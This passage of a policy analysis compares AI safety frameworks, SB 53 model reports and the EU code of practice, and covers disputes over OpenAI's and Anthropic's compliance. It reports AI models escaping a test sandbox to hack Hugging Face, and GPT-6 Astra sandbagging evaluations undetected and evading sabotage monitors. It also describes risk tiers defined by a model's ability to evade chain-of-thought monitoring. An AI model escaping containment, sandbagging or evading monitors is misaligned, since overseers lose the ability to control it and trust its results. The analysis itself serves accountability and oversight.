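| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

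xAI made the other four revisions, and Zhu found no account of any of them. The latest, in June 2026, made 44 material changes to individual commitments. SB 53 was in force by then, so if together these changes were a material modification of the framework, the law required xAI to publish a justification.

Anthropic's account of version 3.0 was long but incomplete. In more than 14,000 words, the company openly defended dropping its promise to pause unilaterally, but it did not mention that it had also dropped a commitment to keep a list of other capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

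Zhu found nine cases in which a company changed its framework without changing the version number. Most of the changes were trivial, but in one from March 2025, Meta narrowed its framework's scope from models that matched or exceeded existing frontier capabilities to only those that exceeded them.

### Whether frameworks are getting weaker

Among the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. This figure includes xAI's revisions but excludes 173 new commitments, 57 of which Meta added in its 2026 revision. If the new commitments are counted too, the share falls to about 48%. The count also gives every commitment equal weight, so losing a promise to pause training counts the same as losing a promise to hold a meeting.

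Even so, the pattern is hard to dismiss. Zhu counted changes that both strengthened and weakened a commitment as weakenings, which could have inflated the result, but excluding them lowers the share only to 70%. Some commitments lost details that had made them checkable. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI-accelerated research had given the example of doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress. The new version refers only to "historical rates", although the announcement described the company's thresholds as "sharpened".

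Companies were also less forthcoming about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. On the strict measure, they failed to identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings in their accounts of the changes. The rate was higher for weakenings in seven of the eight revisions. On the lenient measure, the rates were nearly equal, at 33% for weakenings and 30% for strengthenings. Companies therefore mentioned the general area of a weakened commitment about as often as that of a strengthened one, but they were less likely to make clear how the commitment had changed. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, and changelog writers may simply emphasize the new parts because they are proud of them.

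### How far to trust the figures

The most serious limitation is that no human coded the changes independently of Zhu, who designed the rules and settled the disputed cases. Claude models helped with the first round of coding and did all the repeat coding used to check it. Anthropic, one of the companies in the study, makes those models. The checks show that different models reach broadly similar answers when given Zhu's rules, but not that the rules are right or that a second person would apply them the same way.

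The models' codes agreed well on which changes were material, but less well on whether a company had announced them. Two models that had taken no part in the first round coded a sample of fifty commitments, and their agreement with Zhu on whether changes had been announced was about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That is below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partly announced, which is the distinction between the strict and lenient rates.

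The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The safest reading is that company accounts omit or blur most individual changes, and that the share they omit entirely is much less certain.

The strict rate falls to 49% if one checks each section of a framework for at least one announced change, instead of checking each commitment. The 64% also excludes five Anthropic revisions for which the company published a *redline*, a copy of the text with every edit marked. Zhu assigned those revisions a rate of zero because every change was visible. Including them would lower the overall figure, though perhaps not by much, since the one that Zhu traced contained only five material changes.

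The study covers too few revisions to show yet whether SB 53 has helped. The strict rate was 60% across the three revisions made before the law took effect and 67% across the five made after it. Some of the companies are not clearly subject to the law, and OpenAI and Anthropic now also publish separate documents for legal compliance, so the 30-day rule may not apply to the policies Zhu traced.

### Listing every changed commitment

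Zhu argues that California and the EU ask for the wrong information about changes to safety frameworks. A justification explains why a framework changed, and even the EU's changelog can describe the changes by theme. Zhu proposes that developers list each material change to a commitment and say whether it makes the commitment stronger or weaker, so that readers can check the list against the text. In Microsoft's case, the entry would read something like "reviews every twelve months instead of every six (weaker)".

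The evidence that lists help is suggestive. Companies that published more separate items tended to have lower strict rates, with a correlation of −0.58 across the eight revisions. But the correlation weakens to −0.13 when measured using items per material change. The redlined Anthropic revision provides better evidence. The redline marked all five material changes, while the two written summaries published with it failed to identify two of them.

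Zhu acknowledges that a company could meet such a duty in form only, for instance by publishing a redline that marks every comma and leaves the reader to find the change that matters. Zhu nonetheless suggests that a redline would satisfy the duty. This seems too generous, because the proposed duty includes stating the direction of each change, and Anthropic's redline did not give the direction of two of the five changes.

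A company could also get around a requirement to list changes by deciding that an awkward change was not material, or by describing a weaker threshold as a "refined" one. Anthropic's changelog for its legal compliance document, for example, lists revised risk tiers "to better align with our evolving threat models" without indicating whether they became stricter. Anthropic has also withdrawn the earlier versions of that document, so nobody outside the company can compare them. A company could also write vaguer commitments from the start, so that it would have fewer changes to list.

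Most of these evasions would be easier to expose than a vague justification, because anyone with both versions of a framework can look for changes missing from the list, while it is hard to prove that a stated reason is insincere. This check would require a legal definition of "material", a plain label for each change (stronger, weaker, removed, moved or new) and a rule that old versions stay public. California's existing ban on misleading statements might then apply to a list that left out an important weakening. The EU could start sooner, since its AI Office already receives every update from the code's signatories and could compare the versions itself.

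## Model reports

A safety framework covers all of a company's frontier models, so it can't show how any one of them did in a test. SB 53 leaves that to the model report, which it calls a transparency report. A developer must publish one before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one.

The duty starts when a developer "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Sharing the model mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count, and neither does using it inside the company. A developer could therefore run its own research on a new model for months without having to publish a model report.

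### The two halves of the report

Section 22757.12(c), in the text that AGORA reproduces, divides the report into a descriptive half and a risk half. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must provide seven descriptive items. Large frontier developers must also summarise four things about catastrophic risk. Some of this information already appears in older documents:

| What SB 53 requires | In an AB 2013 summary? | In a 2019 model card? | In a chatbot notice? |
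|---|---|---|---|
| **From every frontier developer** | | | |
| Developer's website | Yes, since the summary appears there | Partly; it names the developer | No |
| A way to contact the developer | No | Yes | No |
| Release date | No; its dates concern the data | Yes | No |
| Languages supported | No | Only if the developer lists them as a factor in performance | No |
| Types of output | No | Partly, under the type of model | No |
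| Intended uses | Partly, under the system's purpose | Yes | No |
| Restrictions on use | No | Partly, under out-of-scope uses | No |
| **From large frontier developers only** | | | |
| Assessments of catastrophic risk | No | No set place, though the ethics section has room | No |
| Results of those assessments | No | No; its results concern ordinary performance | No |
| How far third-party evaluators were involved | No | No | No |
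| Other steps taken under the safety framework | No | No | No |

A developer with a 2019-style model card could copy most of the model report's descriptive half from it. The twelve items in its AB 2013 summary would supply almost none of the report, because SB 53 doesn't require information about training data. A chatbot notice wouldn't help with any of the report's eleven items.

The descriptive items have some value for safety. A researcher who finds a dangerous flaw needs a way to reach the developer, and the release date lets outsiders check whether the report came out on time. But none of the seven items covers what a malicious user could do with the model.

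The risk half covers only assessments that the company carried out "pursuant to" its own framework, so it can omit any test that the framework doesn't call for. Even for the assessments it covers, the law requires only summaries. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), a record of the bill's successive versions, shows that an earlier draft would have made large developers publish a protocol describing "in specific detail" how they test for catastrophic risk. Lawmakers replaced that protocol with a framework describing the developer's approach. The final law encourages developers to match or exceed industry best practice in their model reports but doesn't require it, so a reporting standard such as STREAM remains optional.

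### When a system card counts as a model report

SB 53 lets developers publish the required information "as part of a larger document, including a system card or model card".

The developer still has to supply the content. If its system card omits the supported languages, for example, it must publish them elsewhere. The clause applies to each half separately, so a developer could put the seven descriptive items on a product page and the risk summaries in its system card.

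The clause is convenient for companies but can make the required answers hard for readers to find. SB 53 doesn't regulate the larger document's length or order, or require an index. In a system card as long as Anthropic's from September, the answers may be scattered over 210 pages. The law requires "clear and conspicuous" publication, but a developer could argue that this applies to the card and not to each answer inside it. A one-page index with a page number for each of the eleven entries would solve most of this problem.

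There is still a good argument for the clause, because two documents about one model can become inconsistent, and a risk summary is easier to understand next to the tests behind it. One weakness is that SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk even when the developer wasn't required to make them, so each extra page of a system card adds a little legal exposure. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith reduces that exposure, but a cautious lawyer might still recommend a shorter card.

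### A worked example

Suppose that Larkfield, an invented company with more than $500 million in revenue, releases a model called Heron. It fills in the descriptive half as follows:

- **Website:** Larkfield's home page
- **Contact:** an online form for questions and complaints
- **Release date:** 3 March 2027
- **Languages:** English, Spanish, Mandarin and 37 others
- **Types of output:** text, images and speech
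- **Intended uses:** writing, research, customer service and software development
- **Restrictions:** no weapons work, no unauthorised hacking, no users under 18

A reader learns from this that Larkfield forbids weapons work, but not what Heron would do for someone who ignored the ban. Larkfield could truthfully give the same seven answers for a model with no knowledge of virology and for one that could guide a beginner through growing a dangerous virus. If Larkfield were a smaller frontier developer, its report could end with these answers.

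As a large developer, Larkfield must also report on risk. It might write, "Larkfield assessed Heron for biological, chemical, cyber and loss-of-control risks under its framework. Heron did not reach the threshold for stronger safeguards in any of these areas. An outside evaluator took part in the biology tests. Before release, Larkfield put in place the safeguards its framework requires at this level."

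The reader now knows the company's conclusion, and the Attorney General can sue if it is false, which is an improvement on the descriptive half. But the reader still can't tell how close Heron came to a threshold or whether the tests were any good.

Larkfield could describe the same biology test more fully by reporting that Heron, with its safeguards off, correctly answered 61% of 200 questions on laboratory problems, compared with 48% for the previous model and 55% for human specialists. It could add that its threshold for stronger safeguards is 65%, and that the outside evaluator, who had five days with Heron, raised its score to 64% by using better prompts.

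This version is far more worrying. Heron beat the specialists, and it came within a point of the threshold after only five days of outside work. The 95% margin of error for a score of 64% on 200 questions is

1.96 × √(0.64 × 0.36 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.07,

or about 7 percentage points either way, so the test can't show that Heron is really below 65%. If the next model improves as much as Heron did, it will pass the threshold easily.

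Both versions are truthful, and both seem to satisfy SB 53, which doesn't define "summary". So although the risk half of the report is where a reader can learn about catastrophic risk, the developer largely decides how much to disclose there.

### The EU's Model Report

The EU's code of practice also requires a document called a Model Report. It belongs to the code's Safety and Security chapter, which the European Commission describes as relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. Its main reader is the EU's AI Office, and the code specifies its contents much more closely than SB 53 does:

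| | SB 53 model report | EU Model Report |
|---|---|---|
| Who reads it? | The public | The AI Office; the public gets a summary if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| What must it say about the overall risk? | Summaries of the assessments and their results | A detailed case for why the risk is acceptable, the safety margins, and the conditions under which the case would fail |
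| How must it describe tests? | No set detail | All relevant results, with methods, scoring, elicitation and any human baselines |
| Must it include test material? | No | At least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test |
| What about safeguards? | Steps taken under the framework | Every safety measure and its limitations, plus security for the model's weights |
| What about outside evaluators? | How far they were involved | Their reports, where available, or a justification for not using any |
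| What may the developer redact? | Trade secrets and several kinds of sensitive information | Only what national security law requires |
| When must the developer update it? | With each new or substantially modified model | When the case for acceptable risk weakens, and normally every six months for its most capable models |

If Larkfield had signed the code, the AI Office would receive five of Heron's biology questions with its answers. Reed and colleagues found no sample questions in the three system cards they graded. Larkfield would also have to specify what would undermine its conclusion, which those cards did not do concretely. Larkfield would find it hard to leave out a score of 64% against a threshold of 65%, because the report must cover all relevant results.

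Larkfield has good reasons not to give the public everything it gives the AI Office. Detailed answers about growing viruses, or a list of the ways Heron's safeguards fail, could help an attacker. Published test questions may end up in the training data of later models, which would spoil the test. Competitors would be eager to read the high-level plan that the report must include, which covers the model's development over the next six months and any use of other AI models in that work.

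A regulator may also learn how a developer filtered its training data for safety, which is missing from AB 2013 summaries. The code lists data filtering as an example of a safety measure, so a developer that had removed hazardous biology from its training data as a safeguard would have to describe the filtering and its limits to the AI Office.

The code also allows some reuse. Companies may refer to information they have already given the AI Office in other reports, and may submit the Model Report through a public link. A Californian system card could supply part of the report, but probably not the random samples or the account of how safeguards fail. If the AI Office thinks a company is acting in good faith, it can also accept an interim report at release and the full one up to 15 business days later. The interim report must still include the company's argument that the risk is acceptable.

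European readers may get less information than Californian readers. The public summary only has to describe the results and safeguards at a high level, and a company can remove sensitive commercial information. A company doesn't have to publish a summary for a model that qualifies under the code as at least as safe as a reference model that has already been assessed.

### What the AI Office can check

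The AI Office gets a fuller account, but the developer still writes it. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They object that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. The signatories are campaigning for tougher enforcement, but they are right that relying on these declarations is a weakness. Five random samples would help an official see what kind of test a company ran, but would not reveal that the company had prompted the model badly throughout.

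The Office sent its first formal requests in August 2026, including additional questions for companies whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler. It has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and downstream firms, which give it evidence that didn't come through the company's compliance team. Stan reports that the Commission may now evaluate a model before its release as well.

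In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. According to Uuk, it asked how many had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. A one-off report at release would be poorly suited to such questions, since much of the evidence appears only later.

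### Redactions and confidential summaries in California

SB 53 lets a developer redact parts of its model report when necessary to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer initially decides what is necessary. As with a framework, it must describe and justify each redaction and keep the redacted text for five years.

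In Larkfield's case, a notice might read "test questions removed for public safety", which would be reasonable. "Results removed to protect trade secrets" would be much harder to accept, but a reader couldn't tell from the notice alone whether the stated reason was true. The five-year rule preserves evidence for a later dispute but, unlike the EU code, doesn't require the developer to send the unredacted report to the state routinely.

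A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The public never sees these summaries. Larkfield, for example, might use Heron for six months to write code and run experiments before releasing it. If Heron tried to get around the company's monitoring during that time, outsiders might find out early only through this summary, an incident report or an employee.

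The summaries are due every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses and communicates to the Office. Only staff with a specific need to know may read the summaries, which are exempt from California's public records law. These protections give companies less reason to leave information out.

They also make it hard to know whether the system works. SB 53 requires the Office to review developers' incident reports and, from 2027, to publish anonymised information about them every year. It doesn't require the Office to review the internal-use summaries or report on them. The law also lets officials pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries. The statute doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on the summaries, though a conscientious official would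 surely read them.

Employees provide another check. According to CalMatters, developers may not punish covered employees who have reasonable cause to believe the company has broken SB 53 and tell the Attorney General or federal authorities. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such concerns. An engineer who knew that Larkfield had hidden Heron's 64% score could come forward. This check depends on somebody noticing the violation and being willing to take the risk of reporting it.

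### Outside evaluators and METR's work at Anthropic

SB 53 requires large developers to report on the involvement of outside evaluators, but a developer that used none could apparently comply by answering "none". Under the abandoned audit requirement, which went much further, an independent auditor would have assessed each year whether the developer had substantially complied with its own protocol, and would have sent the Attorney General a high-level summary within 30 days of finishing. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, Scott Singer and colleagues conclude that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", because the law relies on the ability to verify companies' claims.

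For now, outside review depends mostly on what companies agree to. Anthropic has repeatedly let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, read confidential material. These reviews go beyond what SB 53 requires and are roughly the best that a voluntary arrangement has achieved.

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic shared the unredacted text with METR, which commented on both the argument and the redactions. Two months later, METR (2026) was blunter about another Anthropic report, on the risks of automating AI research, finding that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models, and METR thought the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and framing.

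That report had no specific redactions for METR to assess. It relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not published, and METR did not review whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate. A company can thus keep evidence from the public by leaving it out of the report from the start. SB 53's redaction rules don't cover this case, because nothing has been redacted.

Anthropic's next risk report came out in August. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A four-sentence summary by the developer is unlikely to include such a disagreement.

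METR published this review on 5 November alongside a much larger study of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR says the internal data included details of training, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one.

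METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its highest-level conclusions. It had also secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material. The report includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could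 not discuss.

This is better than the notice that SB 53 requires, because an outsider who has read the hidden passages describes how much they matter. Under SB 53, the company that made the redactions describes them. METR's account is still limited, because some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

The public part of the study allows a limited test of the main estimate. On Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index, scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Mowshowitz suspects that these figures are only the part of the case METR could make in public, and that the redacted evidence is stronger. He may be right, but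 METR cautions that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Nobody outside the two organisations can judge which interpretation is best.

Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November about METR's study and its redactions. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the unredacted report. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

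Byrne (2026) replied that day under the same title. He conceded that Anthropic might have a case for withholding the material from the public, but not from a committee that would read it in confidence, and he asked for a copy by 11 December.

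## Legal compliance documents and the policies companies work by

SB 53's model report covers only the assessments that a developer carried out under its own framework, so the report's scope depends on which document the developer calls its framework. A company writes a *compliance document* to meet a legal duty, while its staff use an *operating policy* to decide whether to train, restrict or release a model. One document can serve both purposes, but OpenAI and Anthropic now publish separate ones.

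Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer of Heron, has an operating policy that requires stronger safeguards for any model scoring above 65% on its biology test. Its compliance document, the framework it published under SB 53, promises only "appropriate" safeguards. If Larkfield releases a model that scored 70% without adding safeguards, it breaks its operating policy. But SB 53 requires it to follow only the published framework, and a court would have to decide what "appropriate" means. If Larkfield also announced that it had kept to its 65% rule, the Attorney General could try to sue over a misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

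### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026, nearly five months after SB 53 took effect. It is the framework that SB 53 requires in California, and it also serves in the EU as the public summary of a separate Safety and Security Framework that OpenAI keeps under the code of practice.

The Preparedness Framework of December 2023 remains OpenAI's operating policy. When it announced the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI (2026) called the older document "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. The Preparedness Framework applies regardless of how much computing power went into a model. The Frontier Governance Framework covers only models that meet the legal definitions, mainly ones OpenAI has released. It covers internal use only "in some cases", where the danger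 is that a model gets around oversight.

The two documents also divide up the risks differently:

| Risk | Frontier Governance Framework | Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Tiers 1 to 3 | High or Critical |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tiers 1 to 3, in one category with nuclear and radiological weapons | High or Critical |
| AI that improves AI | Part of loss of control | High or Critical |
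| Loss of control | Tiers 1 to 3, mostly "exploratory" | No category of its own |
| Harmful manipulation, such as election interference | A category, but no tiers yet | No category of its own |

For cyberattacks, the top levels are nearly the same. A model reaches Tier 3 if, given tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on its own. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the Critical level in almost the same terms, so a reader who knows that OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical can infer that it probably belongs in Tier 3.

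Loss of control can't be translated this way. A Tier 1 model can finish complex tasks but deceives only in narrow tests that push it to do so. A Tier 2 model works about as well as a human expert on long projects and can reliably evade detection, even by monitors that read its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before answering. A Tier 3 model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably show whether it is evading human control. The Preparedness Framework's category for AI self-improvement overlaps with this scale, but a model could be good at evading monitors without being good at AI research.

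The Frontier Governance Framework is much vaguer about safeguards. In it, OpenAI promises "appropriate" safeguards and commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels, but it doesn't assign particular safeguards to particular tiers. The framework refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how OpenAI governs deployment, so the legal text depends on the operating policy for the most important decision, whether to deploy a model.

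### Anthropic's pair, and companies with one framework

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes the framework as much less detailed than the policy. It defines risk tiers but doesn't bind Anthropic to particular safeguards when a model reaches one. Under the policy's original commitments, Anthropic would add a certain safeguard or pause if a model gained a certain ability. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog that campaigns for stronger rules, so this is a critic's account of both documents.

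The detailed document also became weaker in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he didn't think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, blamed competition from rivals who were "blazing ahead". The compliance document was already in place by then, so fear of a fine under SB 53 is a poor explanation for the change. Commercial pressure can evidently weaken a promise that has no legal force.

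Google, Meta and xAI each seem to rely on a single framework. This makes some changes easier to trace, such as Meta's softer response to high-risk models, which its changelog recorded. But there are disputes about compliance at these companies too.

Google commits in its framework to running new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it released an updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for hard problems. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later said that it had done further safety evaluations before launch. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its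 own model card, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. This inference is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial, and Google may well have done the evaluations without publishing them.

xAI set itself an unusually clear rule in August 2025. It would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%, and argued that the rule didn't apply to a coding model. SB 53 wasn't in force yet, so this could not have been a violation of it. The case still shows that a precise number is of limited use if the company can decide afterwards which models it covers.

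### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. It was the first model the company rated High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Within days, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53. The Frontier Governance Framework did not yet exist, and the group treated the Preparedness Framework as the document OpenAI had to follow.

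That framework requires special safeguards for models with High cyber abilities, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release. Gallagher points to an inconsistency in the model's safety report. OpenAI wrote in the introduction that it was "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

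Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI was "confident" it had complied. The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the safety report. It reads the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model has both High cyber abilities and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Proxy tests and internal experts' judgement had indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy.

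Both sides accept the High rating, and OpenAI argued that the safeguards weren't required without claiming to have applied all of them. They disagree about what the framework meant and how autonomous the model was. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, who both write about AI safety, reached the same conclusion. On autonomy, the Midas Project argued that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks alone. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

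That admission is the weakest part of OpenAI's case. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says it has treated models as past a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, "out of an abundance of caution". With GPT-5.3-Codex, it was uncertain about autonomy but treated the model as below the threshold. Its argument about wording may be sincere, but it published the clarification alongside the model, although SB 53 would have let it correct the framework first.

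### The missing risk tiers

On 14 September the Midas Project made a new allegation, this time about the Frontier Governance Framework. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the group counted at least three violations, in the releases of a GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI had not published a risk tier for any of these models in any category. The Midas Project was most concerned about loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework doesn't cover.

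OpenAI again replied that it was confident in its compliance. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its work on severe risks, and the Frontier Governance Framework as an explanation of how its practices align with particular legal requirements. In the replies Forlini quotes, OpenAI doesn't dispute that the tiers are missing.

A missing tier number is not by itself a clear violation of the law. OpenAI's framework undertakes to estimate risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", has no tiers for manipulation, and doesn't explicitly promise to publish a model's tier. These terms are looser than Forlini's description, in which OpenAI assigns every new model a tier in all four categories and applies set safeguards at each tier.

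The Midas Project has a better argument based on other parts of OpenAI's framework. OpenAI writes that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, reviews the tiers for each category before accepting the remaining risk, and documents the results in the report SB 53 requires. If OpenAI assessed Astra for loss of control under this framework, SB 53 requires it to publish a summary of the assessment and its results. If it did not assess Astra this way, it seems to have departed from its framework.

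OpenAI could answer that the summary is in the system card. Forlini goes too far in writing that no section of the cards corresponds to any of the four categories. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates the models High for both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on alignment and reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. These results are about loss of control, whatever the heading, and SB 53 doesn't require a tier number.

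Stating a tier would still add information, because a reader can't tell whether OpenAI would place Astra in Tier 1 or Tier 2. Tier 2 requires a model to evade detection reliably across a variety of methods, while OpenAI reports that Astra can do so in some adversarial tests. OpenAI also reports that Astra violates safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. That is reassuring about the model's behaviour but doesn't settle which tier applies, because the tiers concern what a model is able to do.

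According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), the "tier" in its headline is a Preparedness level. OpenAI revised the Astra card several times in September, and none of the changes it logged added a tier. It was still using Preparedness ratings in November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a Preparedness assessment of biological and chemical, cyber, and self-improvement abilities.

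### The Hugging Face incident and the reporting gap

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their isolated environment, reached the open internet and broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face. OpenAI itself disclosed the incident, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that none of these incidents triggered SB 53's disclosure rules. According to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, the state's position was that the Hugging Face incident did not meet the reporting threshold.

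The threshold is high because SB 53 recognises only four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

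A break-in that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion in damage can qualify only under the clause on deception. That clause could arguably apply, since a test of hacking skills isn't necessarily designed to make a model deceive its developer. But a model can escape from a test environment without deception, and somebody would also have to show that the catastrophic risk had materially increased.

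SB 53's other disclosures would not have given the public the missing information. The models were still under test, so no model report was due, and the summaries of risk from internal use are confidential. Senator Wiener told Pho that Newsom had made a mistake in vetoing SB 1047 and signing the narrower law. SB 1047's duties began before training, so it would at least have covered models still under test, but it is unclear whether it would have prevented this escape.

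The framework duty may apply where the incident rules don't. OpenAI states in its Frontier Governance Framework that model execution is "sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that models run in isolation with limited outgoing connections. An investigator could ask whether OpenAI had kept to that. OpenAI might respond that the framework covers unreleased models only in some cases, or that a sandbox can fail even when a company has honestly tried to build a good one.

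### Enforcement and OpenAI's proposed amendments

California's Justice Department opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. The department is also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The subpoena seeks more details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). Attorney General Rob Bonta said in an interview that his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

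This is the closest California has come to publicly enforcing SB 53, its frontier AI law, but it may not count as enforcement of that law. The department's announcement describes an investigation of incidents, not of missing risk tiers or the GPT-5.3-Codex safeguards. In February, the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was looking into the Midas Project's first allegation. As of early December, California had apparently announced no lawsuit or penalty under SB 53, so no court had decided how closely a developer must follow its own framework.

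OpenAI had meanwhile asked for a stricter law. On 21 August it proposed that SB 53 cover frontier models during training and evaluation and require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law, which it had once opposed. A year earlier, in a letter about California's approach to regulation, OpenAI (2025) had asked readers to imagine the Space Race if rules had held back the state's aerospace industry.

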